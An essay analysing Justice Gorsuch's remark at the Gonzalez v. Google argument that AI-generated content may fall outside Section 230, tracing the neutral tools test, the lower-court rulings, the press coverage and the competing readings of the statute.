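# Justice Gorsuch on AI-Generated Content and Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google

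## The statute, the lawsuit and the neutral tools test before February 2023

In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed in a terrorist attack sued Google over the videos that its subsidiary YouTube recommends to viewers. Google's defense rested on Section 230, a 1996 statute that limits online services' liability for content that other people supply. The United States Supreme Court heard argument on February 21, 2023, and disposed of the case that May without interpreting the statute. The lawsuit did not involve AI-generated content, but Justice Neil Gorsuch raised it at the argument. He observed that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, and he asked counsel to assume that Section 230 does not protect such output.

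Gorsuch made the remark during questions about a doctrine called the neutral tools test, and he used words from the statute's definitions. Few people outside a small group of internet lawyers are familiar with either the test or the definitions.

### What Congress wrote in 1996

Section 230's formal title in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, is a fair guide to why it exists. In 1995 a New York court ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy, an early online service, had to answer for a defamatory message that someone else had posted on one of its boards. The court reasoned that Prodigy had become a "publisher" by voluntarily deleting some other messages as offensive or in bad taste, and was therefore liable for whatever it failed to delete. The ruling penalized services for moderating their boards, and Congress removed that penalty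 the next year with Section 230. Christen, Berzon and Gould (2021), in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the appeals ruling that the Supreme Court went on to review, describe the original goal as a modest one, which was to let services do some editing without becoming liable for every unlawful message they left up.

The clause that does the work is (c)(1). It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Suppose a user libels a neighbor on a message board. The neighbor can sue the user. A libel suit against the board's operator fails, because it could succeed only if a court treated the operator as the publisher of somebody else's words. (A companion clause, (c)(2), separately protects services that take objectionable material down in good faith.)

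Congress had defamation in mind but wrote "any information", and courts read the phrase broadly. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *Section 230*, highlights *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 case in which a federal appeals court held that the clause blocks suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding to run, postpone or change a piece. The Gonzalez family's lawyers later tried to limit the statute's protection to those functions. Congress made exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims, but not for civil suits over terrorism.

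An interactive computer service, under Section 230(f)(2), can be an information service, a system or an access software provider, as long as it gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts read this broadly enough to cover ordinary websites. Under (f)(3), an information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Under (f)(4), an access software provider is a company that offers software or tools that perform at least one of a list of functions. These include filtering, screening, allowing or disallowing content; picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting it; and transmitting, displaying, caching, searching, organizing or translating it.

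A single company can meet both the service definition and the content provider definition. In *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, Nelson (2019) explained for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that this overlap matters only when the service created or developed the specific content in dispute. So the law protects a service that handles third-party content but not one that creates or develops content, even in part. Congress did not define "creation" or "development", so the statute does not specify where handling ends.

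Software that digests content is on the (f)(4) list, so a company offering it belongs to the class of businesses that (c)(1) protects. But (c)(1) protects those businesses only for information that came from someone else, and a digest may consist of sentences that the original author never wrote. If one of those sentences libels someone and the original did not, it is hard to say whether the libel is still information "provided by another" or whether the company is partly responsible for creating it. The verbs in (f)(4) suggest that Congress expected services to work on content fairly actively and stay protected. However, (f)(3) covers responsibility "in whole or in part", which, read literally, includes even a small share in creating the content.

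### The Gonzalez family's claim

On November 13, 2015, three gunmen from the Islamic State, or ISIS, fired on diners at a Paris café, in one of several ISIS attacks in the city that day. They killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American studying in Paris. Her father, Reynaldo Gonzalez, sued Google, Twitter and Facebook in June 2016. Other relatives joined him, and by April 2017 Google was the only defendant. The family relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets US nationals recover triple damages for injuries from international terrorism. Congress had expanded the act in 2016 to cover those who aid and abet an attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance.

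The complaint centered on what YouTube did with ISIS videos once they were on the site, and nobody claimed that Google had made any of them. YouTube's software matched videos to viewers by their viewing history, and the family alleged that in doing so it had recommended ISIS videos to users and helped the group spread its message. The family also alleged that two of the twelve attackers had posted links to ISIS recruitment videos and other jihadi videos on YouTube, and that one of the café gunmen had appeared in such a video in 2014. Under a separate theory, the family alleged that Google had approved ISIS videos for advertising and shared the revenue with ISIS. The trial court dismissed the whole suit at the outset, so no court tested these allegations against evidence.

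To get past Section 230, the family argued that their claim had nothing to do with publishing. The Anti-Terrorism Act forbids Wal-Mart to supply ISIS with fertilizer or knives, they reasoned, and it equally forbids Google to supply a communications platform. Christen and colleagues answered that publication was itself the support Google had allegedly given. (They treated the revenue-sharing theory differently. Paying ISIS is not publishing, so Section 230 did not bar that claim, but it failed under the Anti-Terrorism Act.)

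The family also argued that Google had partly created what viewers saw, because its software combined each ISIS video with selected advertisements and other videos into a "mosaic" that no user had uploaded. This argument is closer to the point Gorsuch would later raise. If the court had agreed, Google would have been an information content provider under (f)(3) and would have lost its protection for the mosaic. The judges applied the neutral tools test and rejected the argument.

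### From a roommate site to YouTube

The phrase "neutral tools" comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 Ninth Circuit case, and not from the text of Section 230. The case concerned a website that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. To sign up, users had to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then describe the roommate they wanted on the same three points, using a fixed menu of answers. The plaintiffs sued under housing discrimination law. The court held that by requiring the questions and writing the answers, the site had become a developer of the discriminatory content, at least in part. The site therefore lost its Section 230 protection for that content, but kept it for the "Additional Comments" box, where users could write whatever they liked.

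The Ninth Circuit drew from this the rule that a service develops content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Supplying neutral tools does not count as development, even if users misuse them. The court's example was a dating site from an earlier case, *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), which matched members according to the information they entered. A prankster had used the site to post a libelous fake profile of an actress. The court considered the site's tools neutral because the site had done nothing to encourage the libel and its policies forbade it.

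Eleven years after *Roommates.com*, *Dyroff* applied the same idea to machine learning. Experience Project was a social network where anonymous users joined groups on subjects including dogs, lung cancer and heroin. Its algorithms recommended groups to users based on their posts, and the site emailed them when someone else posted in their groups. Wesley Greer asked in a heroin group where to buy the drug in Jacksonville, Florida. A dealer posted in the same group, the site notified Greer, and the two made contact elsewhere. Greer died of fentanyl poisoning the day after the sale. His mother sued, arguing among other things that the recommendations and notifications made the site a content provider itself. Nelson rejected that argument, writing that these features were tools for helping other people communicate and "not content in and of themselves". She compared them to the open comment box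 in *Roommates.com*, since nobody had required Greer to write about heroin.

That comparison covers what Greer wrote, but it does less to explain why a machine-made suggestion to join a particular group is not a communication from the site. A student note in the *Golden Gate University Law Review*, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, defends the result but faults the court for never adequately defining "content-neutral", a term much of the ruling depended on.

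*Dyroff* was binding in the Gonzalez appeal, and Judge Morgan Christen, writing for the majority in 2021, saw no material difference between the two cases. She acknowledged that YouTube's system was more sophisticated than a search engine that waits for a typed query, but said the principle was the same because the software selected content based on what the user had done. The family had not alleged that Google singled out ISIS videos for promotion or designed YouTube to encourage them, and Google's policies banned them. Christen considered the neutral tools test met because the algorithms treated ISIS's content no differently from any other third-party content.

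In *Roommates.com*, a tool was neutral if it did nothing to prompt the illegality. Christen kept that meaning and added a second, that the software runs the same way whatever the video contains. Software can be neutral in this second sense and still regularly deliver beheading videos to the few people who want them.

The majority limited its ruling in response to Judge Ronald Gould's dissent, which had read it to mean that machine-learning algorithms "can never produce content within the meaning of Section 230". Christen denied holding this and wrote that her point was only that using content-neutral algorithms, "without more", does not make a website liable for what a third party posts. She did not say what "more" would be, and she did not need to because the complaint before her was about recommended videos.

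### Two judges who doubted the result

Gould objected that the seemingly neutral algorithm intensifies whatever it is given. A viewer who asks YouTube for an Elvis Presley song gets a queue of similar songs, which harms nobody, but one who asks for a video of an ISIS massacre gets more massacre videos. Gould would have held that tools stop being neutral when a website knowingly amplifies a message meant to recruit people for a criminal purpose and spreading that message materially contributes to a cause likely to do grave harm.

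Judge Marsha Berzon voted with Christen only because she thought *Dyroff* left her no choice. Gould's attempt to distinguish that case did not persuade her, because selling heroin is also a criminal purpose and Greer's death was surely grave harm. But she argued that a service that guesses at each user's tastes to decide what to send them is acting less like a publisher than like a direct marketer, a matchmaker or a recruiter. No newspaper ever chose articles for each reader that way. She also argued that when YouTube recommends a video, it sends its own message that the viewer may be interested in it. Berzon and Gould both took much of this reasoning from Judge Robert Katzmann's dissent in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a similar suit over attacks by Hamas, heard by the federal appeals court in New York.

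Berzon's reading is the broader of the two because it does not depend on how dangerous the recommended material is. It would put even recommendations of cooking videos outside the statute, although a plaintiff would still have to identify a law that the recommendation broke.

She urged the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its precedents. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit (2022) reported that a request to rehear the case had failed to win a majority of the voting judges, with Gould dissenting again. The family then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Altman, Weininger and colleagues tallied the appeals judges who had faced the issue in *Force*, *Dyroff* and *Gonzalez*. They counted five for protecting recommendations, three against, and Christen, who in their view had decided only that *Dyroff* controlled. The tally is an advocate's, but the opinions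 confirm that two of the three judges on the *Gonzalez* panel thought the statute, read afresh, did not protect targeted recommendations. The lawyers added that if the Ninth Circuit had decided *Gonzalez* before *Dyroff*, Google would have been the one asking for review.

As SCOTUSblog noted, the petitioners conceded that Section 230 protected Google for ISIS's posting of the videos. They asked the Court whether (c)(1) also protects services when they make targeted recommendations of other people's information, or limits their liability only for traditional editorial functions such as deciding whether to display or withdraw it. Either way, the information came from someone else. The lawsuit did not concern generative AI, software that composes new text, images or other material on request. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three months before the argument.

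## The remark about AI poetry and polemics, and whether it is right

Gorsuch's turn came almost fifty pages into the transcript, after several colleagues had pressed Eric Schnapper, the Gonzalez family's lawyer, on where his theory would stop. Gorsuch was unwell and took part remotely (Howe, *Not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet*). Before Gorsuch spoke, Schnapper had attacked the neutral tools test. Justice Clarence Thomas had asked what was wrong with an algorithm that found pilaf videos for people interested in pilaf and, in the same way, ISIS videos for people interested in ISIS. Schnapper agreed that YouTube used one algorithm for everything but said its neutrality "doesn't alter the application of the statute".

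### How Gorsuch built up to the remark

In the U.S. Supreme Court's official transcript, *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC* (2023), Gorsuch began with Section 230(f)(4), which defines an access software provider. He named four of its verbs, "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". He said judges in a First Amendment case might think of those activities as providing content, but the statute seemed to treat them as something different and to protect them. He asked whether Schnapper agreed.

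Schnapper did not, because he thought (f)(4) had no bearing on the case. "We'll get to that in a minute," Gorsuch replied. He asked Schnapper to assume that Google's picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting made it an access software provider, and that Section 230 would normally protect this activity.

Gorsuch did not return to the point, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh took it up when he spoke next. He objected that on Schnapper's reading, the acts that make a website an interactive computer service would also make it lose its protection. Schnapper answered that (f)(2) names three kinds of interactive computer service (an information service, a system and an access software provider) and that the verbs in (f)(4) describe only the software providers. He said YouTube is not one of them. Congress had in mind companies like CompuServe and Prodigy, which in 1996 gave customers diskettes of software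 for getting online. If Schnapper was right, (f)(4) has no bearing on how much a video site may do to content and stay protected, and the first step of Gorsuch's argument fails.

Gorsuch's other premise came from (f)(3), which he said "carves out a scenario where you become a content provider". To become one, a company has to do something beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting, which he understood to be what search engines typically do. Schnapper accepted both premises for the sake of argument.

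The next passage made the news. "As I take your argument," Gorsuch said, the neutral tools rule is wrong because AI can generate some forms of content "even according to neutral rules". As examples, he said that "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today". He continued that such output "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" and "that is not protected", then added, "let's assume that's right, okay?"

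The argument Gorsuch credited to Schnapper was largely Gorsuch's own. Schnapper had objected that lower courts were treating neutrality as a substitute for the requirements Congress wrote. He had come a little closer to Gorsuch's argument earlier, when he told the justices that a site using an algorithm to find the cheapest fare is generating "additional content", but that is very different from a machine writing poems.

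It is hard to tell how firmly Gorsuch held the view. He stated it without hedging and chose the examples himself, but he also presented it as a step in someone else's argument and asked counsel to grant it so that he could get to the question he wanted to ask, "what do we do about YouTube's recommendations?"

Gorsuch's poetry example shows that a neutral tool can still create content. A program can apply the same rules to every request and still produce a poem that nobody had written before. So even if a court finds a tool neutral, it still has to decide who made the content, because under (c)(1) that determines whether the service keeps its protection.

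### Three options and a catalogue

Gorsuch saw a few ways to deal with recommendations. The Court could say that YouTube generates its own content when it tells a viewer what is "up next", or it could say that this is "more like picking and choosing". It could also leave that question undecided, rule that the neutral tools test was mistaken because even neutral tools can sometimes generate content through AI, and send the case back to the Ninth Circuit to consider the question. He asked "What's wrong with that?" about this last option.

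Gorsuch added that the Ninth Circuit "wasn't sensitive to that possibility", which was a little harsh, since Judge Christen had expressly allowed for it. But she had not said when an algorithm does produce content, and a remand would have made her court address that question.

"It's not our theory," Schnapper said, to laughter, but he would take it over what Lisa Blatt, Google's lawyer, was about to argue. Gorsuch said he was not asking whether Schnapper would accept a win "at any cost". Schnapper said there was nothing wrong with the idea. Gorsuch then asked whether it was a correct analysis of the statute's terms, and Schnapper said yes. He said it was close to a point in the family's brief, that an algorithm "can create a catalogue of ISIS videos". He compared the catalogue to a compilation under Section 101 of the Copyright Act, which can be copyrightable even if the items in it are not.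 Such a catalogue would not be third-party content, he said, so Section 230 would not cover it.

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) reproduced the oral argument for Tech Policy Press the next day, but it omits Schnapper's "I'll take it" and gives Section 101 as "Section 10", so the Court's own transcript is the better source for quotations.

Schnapper's catalogue is a poor match for Gorsuch's example of AI poetry. A compilation is copyrightable because of how its author selected and arranged other people's material, and selecting and arranging are very close to the picking, choosing and organizing listed in (f)(4). On the premises Gorsuch had just laid down, Section 230 probably still protects a catalogue of ISIS videos. Schnapper had agreed with Gorsuch's new argument, but his example illustrated an older one, much like the "mosaic" theory that the Ninth Circuit had rejected.

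### What the press made of it

The Washington Examiner gave the firmest account the same day, under the headline *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*. It reported that Gorsuch had mentioned software such as ChatGPT, but he named no product in the exchange. VentureBeat was more careful, using "Hypothetically 'yes'" in its headline and calling generative AI his "hypothetical example". The following day, Perault (2023) wrote in *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT* that Gorsuch had "stated" that the statute would likely not protect large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

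All three quoted the words "Let's assume that's right", so an attentive reader could see that something was hypothetical. But they began the quotation one sentence too late, at the poetry, and left out "As I take your argument". Without those words, Gorsuch seems to be giving his own view rather than restating a lawyer's position.

Other accounts made the opposite error. On a podcast page, Lawfare credited Gorsuch with asking whether Section 230 applies to a model like ChatGPT, but he took the answer to that for granted and asked about YouTube. In 2024, GZERO Media used the word "suggested", which is about right.

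### The text and its authors

Whatever Gorsuch meant by the premise, the best evidence for it is in (f)(3), which makes a company a content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for the "creation or development" of information. Perault, a technology policy scholar, thought it hard to imagine a court finding that a language model plays no part in developing the text it drafts. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets. Perault made an exception for a model that only ranks search results or highlights passages in them.

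Perault did not welcome this result. He feared that lawsuits would keep useful products off the market and favor companies big enough to pay the lawyers. One remedy he considered was for Congress to delete the words "in part", which he thought would protect AI companies when a model produces something illegal in response to a user's prompt. Those two words matter to the premise because they make it enough that the company did some of the creating.

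Section 230 was written by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, and Christopher Cox, a former Republican congressman from California, and both agree with Gorsuch's premise. In September 2023 they argued in *The authors of Section 230* (Wyden and Cox, 2023) that applications such as ChatGPT, "by definition, create content". Cox had been more specific that May, in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023). The interviewer described a case in which ChatGPT had accused a named law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Cox said that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that, in my view".

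In January 2026, users were getting Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real people, and reportedly of children. Wyden repeated in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass* that the statute does not protect chatbots "for content they generate".

Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, and neither man could have had chatbots in mind in 1996. Their agreement still carries some weight, because they come from different parties and neither is hostile to the statute's protection of websites; Cox is a director of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies. But it is premature to say "by definition," because the dispute is over whether a machine's output counts as the company's own creation.

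### The case against

Section 230's defenders disagree about the premise, as the R Street Institute and its cosignatories acknowledged in a coalition letter. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, made the fullest argument against it in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, published by Techdirt in March 2023.

Miers argued that the person typing is the information content provider, because ChatGPT produces nothing until somebody prompts it. She compared the prompt box to the protected "Additional Comments" box on Roommates.com. But users of Roommates.com wrote the comments that other people read, while a person who asks a chatbot about a professor writes only a question. If the reply accuses the professor of an invented crime, nothing unlawful came from the person asking.

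Her argument is stronger when the harmful content comes from the prompt. If someone types a lie about a neighbor and asks for it as a news story, the model has supplied only the style, which may not be enough to count as a material contribution under *Roommates.com*. Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Brown's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), has suggested that the law may end up treating model and user as "some kind of co-creators". The advocacy group Public Knowledge accepted this in *Sorry Sydney* and included the people who wrote the training text as well. Sharing credit this way does little to protect the company, because a co-creator is still responsible "in part" for the content.

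Miers also argued that a model's output is "entirely composed of third-party information", because the model learns from text that other people wrote. She relied on search engine cases. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man sued because Google's results page wrongly suggested that he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that Google won because its automated edits, such as removing spaces and changing the font, had not materially contributed to the alleged libel. Two trial courts also protected autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search. They reasoned that a suggestion shows only that other websites and users have connected a person's name with certain terms.

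Autocomplete is the closer comparison, since a language model also predicts what comes next. But those courts treated autocomplete suggestions as reports of what other people had written or searched for. A chatbot's statement that a professor harassed a student is an accusation, and it may not match anything anyone wrote. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, uses law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, and that nobody thinks this excuses a person who assembles them into a libel.

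Replying to a reader's comment on her article, Miers wrote that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that the user's query was a better basis for her case. By 2026 she had changed her mind about whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies. Brown reports that she now thinks chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the companies at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She would like Congress to write a new immunity for AI, and she finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

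Another argument is that a model is a neutral tool, a view the Congressional Research Service attributes to some scholars, because it picks each word by the same procedure whether the result is defamatory or harmless. Gorsuch's remark was aimed at this reasoning. If using the same procedure were enough, Section 230 would protect a company for every sentence its model wrote, including accusations with no source, and the word "creation" in the statute would have no meaning for machine-generated text.

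A more inventive defense is that the chatbot is the other information content provider, and its maker merely passes along what it produces. The definition of that term covers "any person or entity", and software is not obviously either. Brown also cites Volokh's objection that a libeled person would then have no recourse, since nobody can collect damages from a chatbot.

The strongest textual point against the premise, which Miers did not make, is that the list in (f)(4) includes "translate" as well as "digest". Every word of a translation is new, so new wording alone cannot turn a service into a content provider.

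The information still has to come from someone else, as it does when software translates an existing text. If a newspaper calls a man a thief in Spanish and software translates the accusation into English, the accusation is still the newspaper's. A poem written on request has no original in this sense, and neither does a polemic unless the user supplied its claims.

This objection does not defeat Gorsuch's premise, because he treated digesting content as protected. He said that AI output loses protection when it goes beyond digesting, and some chatbot output does not, so his premise is narrower than the headlines suggested. The Congressional Research Service quotes a group of scholars who place AI products on "something like a spectrum" from a search engine that retrieves to an engine that creates. Poetry and polemics are at the creative end, where the premise is easiest to defend.

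### One question about a restaurant

Suppose someone asks online whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean. The answer is false and damaging, and the owner sues the company that supplied it.

The company might have answered with a link to a review site and a snippet from one review, "I saw a mouse by the fridge." Under Gorsuch's distinction, that is picking and choosing, so Section 230 protects the company and the owner would have to sue the reviewer. Schnapper had conceded this to Justice Elena Kagan a few minutes earlier, saying that if a search engine's snippet calls John Doe a shoplifter, the company is not liable "because they didn't write that". Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often still applies when AI only pulls out quotes and snippets.

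Suppose the company's AI reads forty reviews and writes, "Several customers have seen mice." If several customers did report mice, this is a digest in the ordinary sense, and Gorsuch's line protects it even though no customer wrote that sentence. Perault would disagree. He lists writing text "to summarize the results of a search inquiry" among the things that make a language model a developer of content. He quoted Gorsuch as if they agreed, but they differ on AI summaries, which search engines were just beginning to offer. Gorsuch's version fits the verbs in (f)(4) better, though Perault's is a better fit for the words "in part".

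The American Action Forum, a policy institute, points out that AI search tools paraphrase and sometimes distort their sources. If one customer saw one mouse and the summary calls the kitchen "infested", the most damaging part of the answer came from the company. The term "digesting" leaves open how faithful a summary must be. The material contribution rule from *Roommates.com* is more helpful because a court applying it would compare the sentence with the reviews to see where the libel came from. Under that rule, the company would still be protected for reporting the mouse, but not for calling the kitchen infested.

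Finally, the AI might answer that inspectors closed the restaurant last year after finding rats, when there was no inspection and no review mentions rats. The AI had no source to digest, so under Gorsuch's distinction this answer is generated content, like the poetry, and Section 230 does not protect it. Cox treated the accusation against the professor the same way. The owner would still have to prove libel, because losing Section 230 only removes a defense. But if the statute did protect the company, the owner would have nobody to sue, because no reviewer made the claim about rats.

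## What the United States and Google answered

Malcolm Stewart, a deputy solicitor general, spoke second. The United States was not a party, but the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur* had asked the Court to set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment. Stewart agreed with Google that Section 230(c)(1) covers the videos on YouTube, even when the company knows that a video is defamatory and refuses to remove it. He agreed with the Gonzalez family that the provision does not cover YouTube's own choices about who sees them. But he was not trying to help the family win, since the government's position in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case set for argument the next day, was that nearly identical allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism.

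To explain the distinction, Stewart imagined a state law that protects booksellers from any liability for the content of their books. In his example, a customer asks for a book about Roger Maris, the baseball player, and the bookseller points to the sports table. Nobody could win a lawsuit over that act, but the law would not block one, because it covers only the books' content.

### Thomas asks about AI

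Justice Thomas said he was "still confused" and asked how Stewart would answer Gorsuch's hypothetical about "the artificial intelligence creating content organizational decisions". The wording in the Supreme Court's transcript is ambiguous, so Thomas may have meant AI that creates content, AI that organizes it, or both.

Stewart answered about AI that organizes content rather than AI that writes it. He said "some sort of artificial intelligence" might decide which video goes into which viewer's queue, but the choice would still be YouTube's, because people who post videos there do not send them to particular viewers. He also compared two search tools. Google's recognizes a misspelled name, while the Supreme Court's docket search had found nothing when he left the last letter off "Google". Each site's operator chose how its search would work, so in his view (c)(1) does not apply to either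 choice, although he could hardly imagine anyone being liable for one.

Stewart attributed the AI's choice to the company that runs it. If the same reasoning applies to sentences an AI writes, a company cannot escape responsibility for a libel by arguing that its software picked the words. But Stewart was comparing YouTube with the people who upload videos, and he did not discuss how to divide responsibility between a chatbot's company and the user who types a request.

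### Gorsuch summarizes the government's case

When his turn came, Gorsuch tried to summarize the government's position and asked what he was missing. As he understood it, Section 230 protects services when they pick, choose, analyze and digest content "however they wish", with or without neutral tools. He said it does not protect content they generate beyond those functions, even if neutral rules produced it, and again gave artificial intelligence as an example. He concluded that the Ninth Circuit had used the wrong test and should reconsider the case under the right one.

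Stewart rejected the idea that (f)(4) makes the functions it lists immune. He said the list helps determine which companies (c)(1) protects. A company that sorts and arranges content still counts as an interactive computer service and still gets that protection, but only against liability for third-party content. A company that sorts in an unlawful way, he said, "could be on the hook for that".

Justice Kavanaugh objected, as he had to Schnapper, that this reading made the definition "self-defeating". The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Stewart's reading still protects a service that organizes a billion posts from suits over what the posts say, which are most of its legal exposure. Stewart added that few laws, if any, tell services how to order content. In his view, the First Amendment might defeat a law that forbade search engines to favor their advertisers, but (c)(1) would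 not.

Stewart did not dispute the part about AI-generated content. That is weak evidence that the government saw nothing wrong with it, because he had only a moment to answer and used it to address the part that threatened his case.

### A job site that sorts by race

Stewart's best example was a job site that matches openings posted by employers with qualifications posted by applicants. In his hypothetical, the site's software steers high-paying professional jobs to white applicants and low-paying ones to Black applicants with the same qualifications. Employers wrote all the listings, and nothing is wrong with any of them.

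Taken literally, Gorsuch's summary protects the site, because sending a listing to one applicant and not another is picking and choosing, and the site has generated nothing beyond that. A Black applicant could prove exactly what the software did and still lose at the outset. Gorsuch may not have wanted this result, but he said only "Thank you" when Stewart gave him the example.

Under the government's reading, the suit goes ahead. The site keeps its protection for the listings, so an applicant could not hold it liable as the publisher of an employer's lie about pay. But the discrimination claim concerns the criterion the site used to decide who saw which listings. Liability for using that criterion does not treat the site as the publisher or speaker of any employer's words, so the court would then decide whether the sorting broke discrimination law.

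Google's test leads to the same result for a different reason. Its lawyer, Lisa Blatt, said the test was whether the plaintiff's harm comes from third-party information or from the website's own conduct or speech. Justice Sotomayor had imagined a dating site that would not match Black people with white people. When Justice Barrett asked whether Section 230 would shield it, Blatt said "Absolutely not." She explained that a discrimination claim is about treating people differently regardless of the content. By that reasoning, the job applicant's harm comes from the racial sorting, not from anything in the listings.

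The United States and Google disagree about content that is harmful before an algorithm recommends it. Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer who had filed a brief on the platforms' side, explained why to Douek in *Tech Law SCOTUS Superbowl First Half*, a podcast recorded later that day. A housing ad can be lawful until someone targets it by race, whereas an ISIS video is dangerous before any algorithm recommends it. Google's test therefore bars the Gonzalez family's suit because the harm comes from the videos, while the government's reading does not bar it because YouTube itself decided to push them to particular viewers.

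Barrett doubted that Google's distinction would work. She asked about software designed on the assumption that white readers want news about white people, which screens out stories on racial justice. Blatt said Section 230 wouldn't protect that either, but that nobody could sue a website for celebrating Black History Month. Barrett suggested Blatt was "just fighting on the liability", meaning that she was arguing over who should win such cases, when the issue was whether (c)(1) bars them from being brought.

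### Blatt agrees with Gorsuch, up to a point

Gorsuch gave Blatt a shorter version of his reading. He said that Section 230 protects picking, choosing, analyzing and digesting, and that providing content "must be something more than that". Blatt called this "absolutely correct" and added that a service cannot become the creator or part developer of information just by sorting it.

She must have meant something narrower than the summary Gorsuch had put to Stewart, because if (f)(4) made all sorting immune, she would have had to defend the dating site. Her answer makes sense if the (f)(4) verbs only help to show who created the content, and whether a suit over the sorting can proceed then depends on her harm test. This reading puts her fairly close to Stewart on the definitions. Only Schnapper insisted that (f)(4) did not apply to YouTube at all, and he repeated this in his rebuttal.

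Gorsuch then asked whether there was still "some residual content" for which a service could be liable. Blatt began by saying there was none on this complaint. Gorsuch agreed but said he was asking in the abstract, and she conceded that there was.

She had already told Justice Alito that if YouTube labeled certain videos as coming from responsible news providers, the label would be Google's own content. She had also described a continuum from headings such as "Up next", which she considered inherent in publishing, to endorsements by which a site adopts someone else's content as its own. Chief Justice Roberts was not persuaded that headings like "Up next" are inherent in publishing. The videos "just don't appear out of thin air", he said, and the targeting is Google's, not the uploader's.

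These examples all concern what a website adds to someone else's video. A service that writes everything the user reads has no obvious place on Blatt's continuum, but it seems unlikely to be better protected than one that adds a label.

### The three objections

Gorsuch listed three problems with the neutral tools test. He said its language "isn't anywhere in the statute". He also said that algorithms can generate content just as people can, so using an algorithm does not prove that a company generated no content. Finally, he was "not even sure any algorithm really is neutral", because companies design most of them to maximize profits, and some may contain a point of view or discriminate.

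The second objection repeats the point about poetry and polemics. Gorsuch had presented it to Schnapper and Stewart as part of their own arguments, but he presented it to Blatt as his own, calling these objections "my problem" with the test and adding "it seems to me". So he did believe that an algorithm can generate content. He did not repeat, as his own view, that Section 230 leaves such content unprotected, but that follows fairly directly from the distinction he had just drawn between services and content providers.

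His third objection doesn't fully address Judge Christen's reasoning. She had called YouTube's software neutral because it treated ISIS videos like any other videos, and software that maximizes profits can do that. In his rebuttal, Schnapper offered a better reason to doubt that such software is neutral. An algorithm might detect that most people who attended Spelman and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, now live in Prince George's County, Maryland. It might then show Black users videos about living there and white users videos about Montgomery County, even though nobody had programmed it to sort by race. Schnapper thought a company could no longer call this neutral once it knew what the algorithm was doing.

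Blatt denied that neutral tools was the Ninth Circuit's test and did not answer the objections one by one. She said it was "one sentence", or maybe two, and was "almost making fun of the complaint". Her account is hard to reconcile with Christen's opinion, which relied on neutral tools to reject the claim that Google had helped create what viewers saw. Google (2026) has since cited "This Court's Neutral-Tools Precedents" to support its position in a brief for a different appeal.

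Blatt gave a stronger answer when Gorsuch asked whether the case should go back if he was right about what the Ninth Circuit had held. She said no, because the family had never alleged anything wrongful apart from the videos, or even that YouTube had shown an ISIS video to someone who was not looking for one. Even with a corrected test, the court would be considering the same complaint, which alleged nothing like a machine writing polemics.

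### A test without a defender

Gorsuch told Blatt, "You're not defending the neutral tools principle either." Schnapper had already said at the start that an algorithm's neutrality does not change how the statute applies, and Stewart had told the justices that neutrality "is not part of the 230(c)(1) analysis". Stewart thought neutrality mattered a great deal under the Anti-Terrorism Act, where a company that gives terrorists special treatment is much more likely to be liable than one that treats them like everyone else.

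Blatt had taken an equally broad position when Justice Kagan asked her about "a pro-ISIS algorithm", designed to give people ISIS videos they had not requested and had shown no interest in. Blatt said that Section 230 would still protect the service, apart from the statute's exception for federal criminal law. When Kagan asked, Blatt agreed that it made no difference under the statute whether an algorithm was neutral or pushed a particular message. Kagan then asked about a pro-defamation algorithm, where the complaint would be that the company chose to broadcast a libel to millions of people who would otherwise never have seen it. Blatt compared this to a television channel deciding to rerun its most violent shows, which she considered part of publishing.

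Yet Blatt told Gorsuch that she was "absolutely" defending neutral tools "with respect to Justice Kagan's question". The two answers are compatible. She read (c)(1) as protecting a service whether or not its algorithm is neutral, but she offered neutrality as a narrower way to decide this case. A justice who could not accept protection for the pro-ISIS algorithm could still rule for Google, because the family had not alleged that YouTube's algorithm favored any content.

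Gorsuch spent three exchanges criticizing a test that none of the lawyers thought the statute required, which helps explain why they barely contested his point about AI. The family and the government wanted the Ninth Circuit's judgment set aside, and Google could agree that algorithms sometimes generate content without weakening its defense of YouTube.

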